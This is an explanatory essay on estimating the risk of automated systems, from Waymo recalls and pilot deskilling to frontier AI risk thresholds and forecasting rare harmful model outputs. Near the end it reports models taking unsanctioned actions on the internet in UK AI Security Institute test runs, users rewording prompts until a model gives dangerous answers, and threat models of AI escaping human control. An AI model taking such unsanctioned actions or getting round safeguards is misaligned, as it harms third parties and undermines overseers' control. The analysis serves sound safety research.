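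But 24 harmless entries are weak evidence that entries are safe. If one in 20 led to a serious injury, there would be about a 29 percent chance of seeing none in 24. At the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days, or about 100 a year, a one-in-20 risk would mean five serious injuries a year, while a one-in-1,000 risk would mean one every ten years. The record is consistent with either rate. It is also weaker evidence than 24 independent trials would be, because seven cars passing the same cones on the same day are closer to one trial than to seven.

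The lack of collisions also depended partly on other people. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car on 6 November to make it slow down, which road workers can't do.

The order is probably justified because milder measures had just failed. Waymo had paused, repaired the software, resumed, and narrowed its limits again, and the entries continued. A ban on all freeways is much wider than the failure region, but the cars can recognise its boundary. City streets, where the record is strong, remain open. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A ban that lasted for years without a stated standard of evidence would be much harder to defend.

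### Why a repaired failure comes back

Waymo finished sending out its school-bus repair on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had found happened after Waymo finished sending it out.

The repair was clearly incomplete, but it may still have helped a great deal. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the repair, so the monthly rate of incidents could have either fallen or risen even if most of them came afterwards. Suppose there were 100 incidents in all. If 60 came in the year after the repair, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 5, despite a growing fleet. If 90 came afterwards, the rate would have risen from 5 a month to 7.5.

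Such failures recur partly because a repair addresses one cause, while the public and the regulator see the outcome, which can have several causes. Waymo stopped its cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way. That repair might not help when a car passes a bus because a truck hid the stop arm or low sun washed out the lights. Engineers who describe the failure region as "stopped school buses" may have removed only one of several regions that fit that description.

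Repairs also trade one hazard against another. Part of the freeway repair was to give construction zones more priority over other dangers. With too much priority, a car might brake hard on an open freeway because of a few stray cones, and the driver behind might hit it. Waymo therefore has to balance these risks, and an unusual layout of cones can make that balance wrong again.

It takes a long time to find out whether a repair for a rare fault has worked. Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 freeway miles a week and enters a closed lane once every 2 million miles, which is about once every four weeks. Even if the repair does nothing, there is a 37 percent chance that the next four weeks will pass without an entry. The company would need about 12 weeks without an entry to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. The earliest new Waymo entry that Tiền Phong lists came in October,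 more than three months after freeway rides began to resume, and a clean record of that length might have looked convincing.

### More miles and new places

In the three months to June 2026, Waymo's taxis drove 50.7 million miles without a driver, about as many as in the four years covered by the IIHS study. A failure that happens once in 50 million miles would have happened about once in those four years. It would now happen about once a quarter, and about every nine days with a fleet ten times as large.

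The number of accidents can therefore rise while the cars get safer. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, although the rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. If mileage triples and the crash rate halves, the number of crashes rises by half. People who judge automation by total harm can accept this as long as each mile replaces a more dangerous mile driven by a human. But it is a problem for anyone who limits the number of disasters per year, because the permitted rate per mile has to fall as fast as the fleet grows.

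As Waymo expands, its cars also reach new places, where the failure region may be a different size. On 21 November 2025 the DMV opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California to Waymo's cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo's safety figures come from cities with no appreciable snowfall, but the company now also offers rides in Denver. Snow hides lane markings and lengthens stopping distances. The cars may cope well with it, but 271.3 million miles without snow are almost no evidence either way. An average from the old areas can be applied to new ones only if somebody shows that the important conditions are alike.

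### Cars that fail together

Waymo's cars run the same software and so have the same flaws, which is why seven of them could enter the same roadworks on one day. In Waymo's recall reports on school buses, floods and freeway construction, the estimated share of vehicles with the defect is 100 percent.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The cause can be a shared flaw, such as a software error, or a shared condition, such as a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights. CBS News mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

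Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If they stall independently, ten or more will stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they always stall together, all 1,000 will stall about once every three years. Both cases average one stall a day, but one stalled car is a nuisance, while 1,000 at once might block ambulances across the city. An analyst who multiplies the severity of one stall by the number of stalls will miss this difference. She has to treat the shared failure as a separate event with its own severity and likelihood.

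Using several different programs helps less than it might seem, as Knight and Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, each working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify for the experiment.

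In the million-input test that followed, six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 130 times expected if failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson's counts also show how much a backup helps. If three of the programs, picked at random, decided by majority vote, they would fail on about 37 inputs in a million. That is about 19 times better than one program alone, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have been more than 600 times better. These were small programs written by students, so the exact figures don't apply to cars. But a city that licensed three robotaxi companies instead of one could expect the same kind of partial benefit. The companies are unlikely to share a software bug, but their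 cars may all have trouble with a hidden police officer.

A large advantage of shared software, though, is that one repair can improve every car. Waymo sent its school-bus update to 3,067 vehicles in 12 days. Persuading 3,067 people to drive more carefully around school buses would take much longer, and some would forget. If a repair keeps every car from repeating a mistake, automated cars could soon be far safer than human drivers, who each have to learn the lesson for themselves.

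The value of fleet-wide software updates depends on whether the repairs work, and the freeway and school-bus recalls show that they sometimes don't, or work only partly. An update can also spread a new fault. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident followed within days. Companies can limit the damage by sending each release to a few cars first. But those cars may not meet enough school buses to reveal the problem, so a staged release offers the least protection against the rarest faults.

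### Evidence that a region has edges

Failures per encounter are a better measure of whether a failure region is under control than failures per mile, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting the difficult condition. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 different lane closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the chance of entry below about 1 in 1,000 per closure, with 95 percent confidence. The closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and weather, and a regulator should count ten cars passing the same cones as roughly one encounter. The regulator could then multiply this upper limit by the number of closures the fleet is likely to meet in a year to estimate an upper limit on expected entries.

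A regulator can also look at how often new kinds of failure turn up. There is a simple estimate for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly

kinds seen exactly once / total failures seen

If a company has recorded 200 failures, including 20 kinds that have each appeared only once, about one in ten future failures will be of a new kind. If only two kinds have appeared once, the figure is one in 100, and the list is probably close to complete. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into kinds, and it holds only while the software and the places where it operates stay much the same. Waymo's five recalls in a year are too few for this calculation, but a list of floods, closed lanes and hidden police officers doesn't look nearly complete.

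Tests near the edge of the region are useful too. Engineers could stage a lane closure on a track and remove the cones one at a time. If the car slows down as the closure gets harder to see, the company can set the car's operating limits well before the point of failure. But if the car handles a closure marked by eight cones perfectly and drives straight through one marked by seven, no safety margin will be reliable. The engineers should repeat these tests after every software update, since the edge may have moved.

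It also helps if the car does little harm when it gets the boundary wrong. Waymo's June update made its cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone. A car that enters a closed lane at 20 miles an hour has a ninth of the energy it would have at 60, and the workers have three times as long to get out of the way. Slowing down puts a limit on severity that the company can test directly, though it doesn't make the failure region smaller.

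An outside assessor would need the company's records for most of this. She would have to know how many closures and school buses the cars met, which software each car was running, and how close the near misses were. IIHS points out that American companies don't currently have to disclose even how many miles their cars drive.

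## Can people cover the conditions the machine cannot handle?

Many machines have a person standing by for conditions the machine handles badly. Airline pilots watch the autopilot, and some cars steer themselves on motorways if the driver is ready to take the wheel. Regulators often count on this person when they estimate expected harm. In the earlier example, leaving the failure region to people cut serious injuries from about 6 to about 2 per million trips.

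That result assumes the person takes over in time and then drives well. In this example, taking over in time matters much more. Only 1,000 of the million trips are in the region, so a person who drove them 50 times as dangerously as usual would cause about half an injury. If the person never took over, the machine would cause four injuries on those trips.

### The chance that a failure gets through

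Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F, A) × S

P(F) is the probability that the machine fails, and S is the average severity of harm when it occurs. A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. It rises when the machine makes more of the decisions, when people find the machine harder to override, and when they take longer to notice a failure. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation.

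Srivastava and Sah illustrate the theory with software that assesses 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 3 percent of them wrong, with each mistake that gets through costing $50,000. If 85 percent of the mistakes get through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15 percent through, it is $225,000. Srivastava and Sah invented these figures and leave it to others to test the theory on real systems.

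They also treat the middle term as the chance that a failed output takes effect, which assumes that every uncaught failure does harm. This assumption is too pessimistic for many machines. Waymo's cars, for example, entered closed lanes at least 24 times without a reported injury.

More importantly, they treat machine reliability and supervision as separate investments, even though a supervisor who sees fewer failures may become worse at catching them. Suppose a car fails 100 times per million trips, its supervisor catches 90 percent of the failures, and each one she misses seriously injures one person. Engineers then reduce failures to 10 per million trips.

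| Failures per million trips | Share the supervisor catches | Serious injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

An analyst who assumes that the supervisor stays as good as before expects injuries to fall from 10 to 1. If the supervisor now catches only half of the failures, injuries fall only to 5. The car is still safer, but it prevents 5 injuries rather than the expected 9.

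If the supervisor was very good, a smaller drop in her catch rate is enough to cancel the improvement in the car. Suppose she used to catch 99 percent of failures, so that the original car caused one injury per million trips. A drop to 90 percent would cancel the tenfold improvement, and a drop to 80 percent would double the original injury rate. Few companies would notice a change that small without measuring it.

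### Why supervisors might get worse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with factories and power stations in mind. She points out that a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible still leaves them the tasks he can't work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and the operator has to do them with less practice than before.

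Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when she has to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than she would in normal operation.

An operator who takes over in an emergency may also not know what the process has been doing, because she has no time to find out. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state.

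Close watching wouldn't fully solve this, because people can't keep it up. According to studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also worries that later supervisors of an automated plant will lack the skills to run it by hand. The first supervisors have those skills because they used to run it that way. A company could therefore collect years of good evidence about its supervisors, but that evidence would no longer apply once they retired.

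### What happens in experiments

Researchers have tested part of this question by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail. Across 18 such experiments, people with more automation generally performed better while it worked and worse when they had to take over. On a scale from +1 (more automation always helps) to −1 (it always hurts), the average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over, which only nine of the experiments measured.

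The loss was much larger when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. In experiments that made this change, the figure for taking over was −0.90, though the published results suggest that it comes from only two of them. One plausible reason for the larger loss is that people understand the situation better when they choose the actions themselves.

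*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using less automation resolved it faster.

Experiments like these are good evidence about cause because the researcher controls how much automation people get. But most participants in the 18 experiments were students, who hadn't built up years of manual skill that they could lose. The averages also show only whether performance got better or worse, so we can't convert −0.34 into the share of failures that a supervisor would miss. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

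### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours and had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their ability to steer by hand, even though only two said they ever practised with all the aids turned off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three went below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

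The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was incorrect. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.) Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues could not establish that automation caused this, because they had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it and had not tested the same pilots years earlier. Perhaps false airspeed readings would confuse almost anyone. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more mistakes, but the wandering may not have caused them.

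The test was also harder than a real flight. The researchers turned off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures and told the copilot not to point out problems. A stall warning isn't a crash, so the result doesn't mean 15 out of 16 failures would end in disaster.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 suffered a similar failure on 1 June 2009. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 as it cruised over the Atlantic at night. The readings disagreed for about a minute and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

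The BEA found that the two copilots, who were flying while the captain rested, had no training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Because of automation, they had rarely needed to do it. But one accident can't show whether long use of the autopilot had weakened their skills or they had never learned this one.

It also cannot show how often crews fail. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and those crews kept control. If these were all the cases, one crew in 14 failed, or about 7 percent. With so few cases, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about a third, which is too wide a range for estimating expected harm.

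### Doctors after the software arrives

Some evidence comes from everyday medical work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the software was on. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval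 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but different patients or busier doctors could still explain some of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

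A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used the software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before that period and 27.2 percent after it. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

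Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial can't settle this, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over those months could have hidden a loss.

Expected harm depends on how the loss compares with the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection falls by 6 points whenever the software is off, a clinic would still find more adenomas overall unless it was off for more than about 57 percent of colonoscopies. But in the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients even with the software on, a lower rate than before the clinics adopted it. If that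 fall was real and the software caused it, the clinics did worse than before whether the software was on or off.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 miles an hour. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

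The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can produce. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

The evidence on ordinary drivers is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies that found drivers looked away from the road much more when a partly automated system was on. The Tempe crash shows how badly a safety case can go wrong if it assumes that the person in the driver's seat is watching the road, though it can't show how common such inattention is.

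### Training and warnings

One response is to give supervisors more practice. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them use a simulator if that is impractical. Practice should work well for a failure that engineers can predict and that always needs the same response, but it is less promising for unfamiliar failures. In the 747 simulator, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots' training covered only a few familiar failures.

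Bainbridge adds that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice at work. A company that automates to save on skilled staff may not want to pay for that training.

Warnings help if the machine can detect that it is failing and the person has enough time to act. An alert 0.2 seconds before a crash is useless, since the car in Tempe covered only about 11 feet in that time. An alert when the car first detected Herzberg might have saved her. But a car that sounded an alarm whenever it could not reliably identify an object could produce many false alarms. If a real danger occurs on one trip in 10,000 and a false alarm on one in 100, only about 1 percent of alarms are real, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them.

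Even a timely warning has to make clear what is wrong. Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond within seconds failed partly because a faulty sensor set off several warnings at once.

### Stopping automatically or removing the supervisor

If stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the machine should stop without waiting for a person. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses built up steadily, an automatic halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

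An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Bainbridge thinks a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers shouldn't build the process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

For a car, that response might be emergency braking. The Volvo in Tempe came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system disabled it while the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with it on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

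A company could also remove the supervisor, as Waymo has done in its taxis. This makes sense if the machine is safe enough alone, perhaps because the company keeps it out of conditions it cannot handle. Otherwise, even a poor supervisor is useful, since one who catches half of the failures halves the harm. The exception is a supervisor who often takes over when nothing is wrong and causes accidents the machine would have avoided.

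Another possibility is to swap the roles, so the person does the job and the machine checks for mistakes. This keeps the person in practice and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human monitors. But this gives up much of the benefit of automation if the machine does the routine work far better than people do.

### Measuring the supervisor

For a particular system, a regulator needs to know how many failures get past the supervisors who will use it. Srivastava and Sah recommend recording near misses, meaning failures that somebody caught before they did harm. Accident records alone can't show whether a machine rarely fails, or often fails but has excellent supervisors.

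If failures are too rare to provide enough data, the regulator can stage them without warning, in a simulator or on a track. The supervisors should be ordinary staff who have used the machine for months, and each should face only one staged failure, because someone who has just been surprised will be watching for the next one. If 100 supervisors take part and ten miss the failure, the true miss rate is probably between about 5 and 18 percent. The regulator can put the upper figure into the loss formula and see whether the system still passes.

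She should repeat the test whenever the machine becomes much more reliable. A company could find out whether automation is causing any decline by randomly assigning supervisors to normal use or to extra manual practice, then staging the same failures for both groups. If the group with extra practice caught more failures, that would show that ordinary use leaves supervisors short of skills they need, and the difference would measure how many more failures they could catch with the practice.

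## Does the test carry over to advanced AI systems?

A regulator can stage the same failure for 100 supervisors because she knows what job the machine does and roughly how it fails. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, has a nearly unlimited operating domain. The same model might translate a letter, write code for a hospital and answer questions about poisons, so there is no single human performance to compare it with.

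An advanced AI system's worst failures can also be of a different kind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at a useful task, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something harmful. A driverless car entering a closed lane is a hazard of incompetence, while a model giving a terrorist correct instructions for a weapon is a hazard of competence.

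The likelihood of failure is harder to define for more competent systems. Rain and low sun occur regardless of a car's weak points, but people who want a dangerous answer from an AI system can keep rewording the question until they get one, then share the wording. A set of inputs that cause failures might include only one in a billion ordinary questions, yet it could include most of the questions these people ask.

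### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition doesn't require multiplying the two, since aviation ceilings and risk matrices combine them in other ways.

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Suppose a hospital's software prevents ten deaths a year among most patients but causes one among people with a rare condition. The software saves lives overall, but the manufacturer still has to show separately that the risk to people with the rare condition is acceptable. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning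 after they leave the factory, the Act doesn't fully settle how to make that judgment.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act classes it as posing systemic risk, and the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The amount of calculation is only a crude sign of danger, but it is easy to measure.

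A European code of practice from 2025 lets developers choose the format of their risk estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists a score, a matrix and a probability distribution among the options, so a developer can write "unlikely" and "high impact" without giving a number. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of its capabilities, and users who get around its safeguards.

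### Limits on risk and limits on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes risk thresholds for AI, which are limits on tolerable risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. For example, a developer could be required to ensure that a new model does not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated amount. A capability threshold is the level of ability beyond which the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

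Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator lets a new model add at most 1 in 10,000 to this. A model that doubled every group's chance would add 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer could set a capability threshold at the point where tests show that the model raises a group's chance by a tenth. Or it could release the stronger model with safeguards that stop nine out of ten groups from getting any help. But if there are really 100 groups, either choice adds ten times the permitted risk.

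Koessler and colleagues recommended using the risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold when deciding on a release. They preferred it because testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model can do something, but hardly anyone can estimate how much harm will follow. There have been few incidents, nobody understands very well why the models fail, and companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. For example, a company knows how people use its model, while an intelligence service may know how many terrorist groups are interested in it.

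They still wanted the risk threshold because it puts different dangers into the same unit. Without one, a company might be strict about biology and lax about hacking without noticing. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit is a value judgment, though, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

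Two years later, developers were still mostly using capability thresholds, according to Ziosi and colleagues, who drew largely on company frameworks from 2025. Companies revise these frameworks often. At Meta, crossing a threshold could stop a release or even development, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggered progressively stricter safeguards. The frameworks often left out the safety margin called for in the European code. They also tended to cover each danger separately, without a rule for adding them up.

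A capability threshold is closer to a limit on severity than to a limit on risk. It reflects what a model could help somebody do, but not how many people would try or how well their targets are defended. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict if almost nobody is in a position to misuse the capability. It can also be too lax, because a model that helps millions of people slightly may do more harm than one that helps ten people a lot.

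Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. This makes sense when the danger existed before AI, but the result depends on the baseline. If each release may be 5 percent riskier than the models already on the market, 15 releases can double the risk even though each one passes. A fixed baseline, such as the world before these models, would prevent this.

### Building an estimate from steps

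Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, want developers to write out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how severe the harm would be. Independent experts would audit this risk model, and regulators would compare its results with limits set beforehand.

Cybercrime is one of the easier cases. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 50 small companies a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected loss is

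100 × 50 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $10 million a year

If AI lets each group attack 100 companies instead of 50 and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected loss triples to $30 million, even though both changes are fairly modest. Researchers could check the inputs with experiments in which people attempt parts of an attack with and without AI, and insurers could soon tell from their records whether losses were rising as predicted. Expected harm works well here because the events are common and society can recover from each one.

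There are no failure records for general-purpose models escaping human control. Engineers can assess a power station by combining the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network has no comparable parts. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless adapt the nuclear industry's method, probabilistic risk assessment. An assessor starts with a list of the model's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. She takes one item at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level, and asks what harm would become possible. She then traces a path from the model to the harm, working forwards from the ability and backwards from the damage, and assigns each step a band of likelihood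 and severity. She must record her evidence and assumptions, and a team of assessors compares and revises its estimates.

The probability bands are deliberately wide, often a factor of ten, because an exact figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But the range widens when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the whole path has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not use that range to decide whether to approve the model, because the limit falls inside it. She could still use the estimates to choose which step to investigate, since narrowing the band for any step narrows the range for the whole path.

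A group skilled enough to complete one stage of an attack is also more likely than average to complete the next, so multiplying average success rates can underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook this.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Part of the likelihood may be measurable. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions before releasing it to people who will ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the behaviour that would appear only at the larger scale.

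A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Each question therefore has its own probability of eliciting the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A test can show that some questions are riskier than others even if the model refused every time.

The method has four steps:

- Collect test questions of the kind that users will ask.
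- Estimate the elicitation probability of each one, p.
- Take the ten questions with the highest values and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Plotted against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, these scores should lie close to a straight line.
- Extend the line to estimate the worst question in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest question in a typical hundred has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the converted scale means the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

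| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first thousand questions once would almost certainly see only refusals. But she could tell from the forecast that at least one of 100,000 users was likely to find a question that worked after a few dozen attempts.

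Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, using machine-written requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, some as small as 100, the figure was 72 percent. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method, so most of the errors were on the cautious side.

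Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure, since a tester would need about a million answers to see a one-in-a-million event once. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. This is quick, but it misses dangerous help that the model words differently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes steering the model's internal activity towards rare outputs and estimating their probability from that. This is similar to how a driving simulator makes dangerous cut-ins more common and then corrects for the increase. The paper suggests using these estimates in the forecasting method.

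The forecast assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did and won't adapt when the model refuses, but determined attackers do adapt. It also predicts dangerous answers rather than injuries. Before a dangerous answer led to a death, someone would still have to acquire materials, make them work and escape notice, and the forecast contains no information about those steps.

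### What a test rate leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs in summer 2026. That is about 8 percent of runs, but with a sample of this size the true rate for such tests could plausibly be from about 4 to 15 percent. Counting runs gives a better rate than counting actions, because a model that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another in the same run.

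That 8 percent doesn't mean 8 percent of ordinary uses would go wrong. Testers often choose tasks that give a model a chance to misbehave, whereas most users want something like a summary or a recipe. Testers may also switch off safeguards to see what the model would do without them. A rate measured that way doesn't reflect the safeguards' effect, but the AI Act's test applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

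To estimate how often a model will take unsanctioned actions with safeguards in place, a regulator needs to know how often the safeguards fail. Suppose a company runs a million comparable tasks a day, and without safeguards the model would take an unsanctioned action in 8 percent of them. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of those actions would leave about 800 a day, while safeguards that stop 90 percent would leave about 8,000. The regulator has to test the safeguards on actions the model actually attempts, because a filter that catches nearly all the crude attempts and none of the subtle ones could score 99 percent and still miss every action that matters.

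The unprotected rate is still worth knowing because safeguards sometimes fail completely. For example, thieves who copy a model can run it without the company's filters. But rates of this kind don't measure severity. An unsanctioned action might be a harmless visit to a web page or an attack on a stranger's computer, and a count of 19 gives both the same weight.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

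A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. If it publishes an estimate, critics can at least challenge its reasoning. For example, if a developer says that an attack is unlikely because few groups could obtain the materials, a specialist can dispute that reason more easily than a general assurance that the model is safe.

Rough numbers are especially useful for comparing options. Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone or only to companies it has checked, and the checks would keep out nine in ten of the people likely to misuse it. Even if nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster from misuse under full release is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 a year, restricted release cuts that chance by about nine-tenths, provided the people who get through are no more dangerous than the rest. The developer can compare the options without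 knowing the original chance because it affects the risk of both equally.

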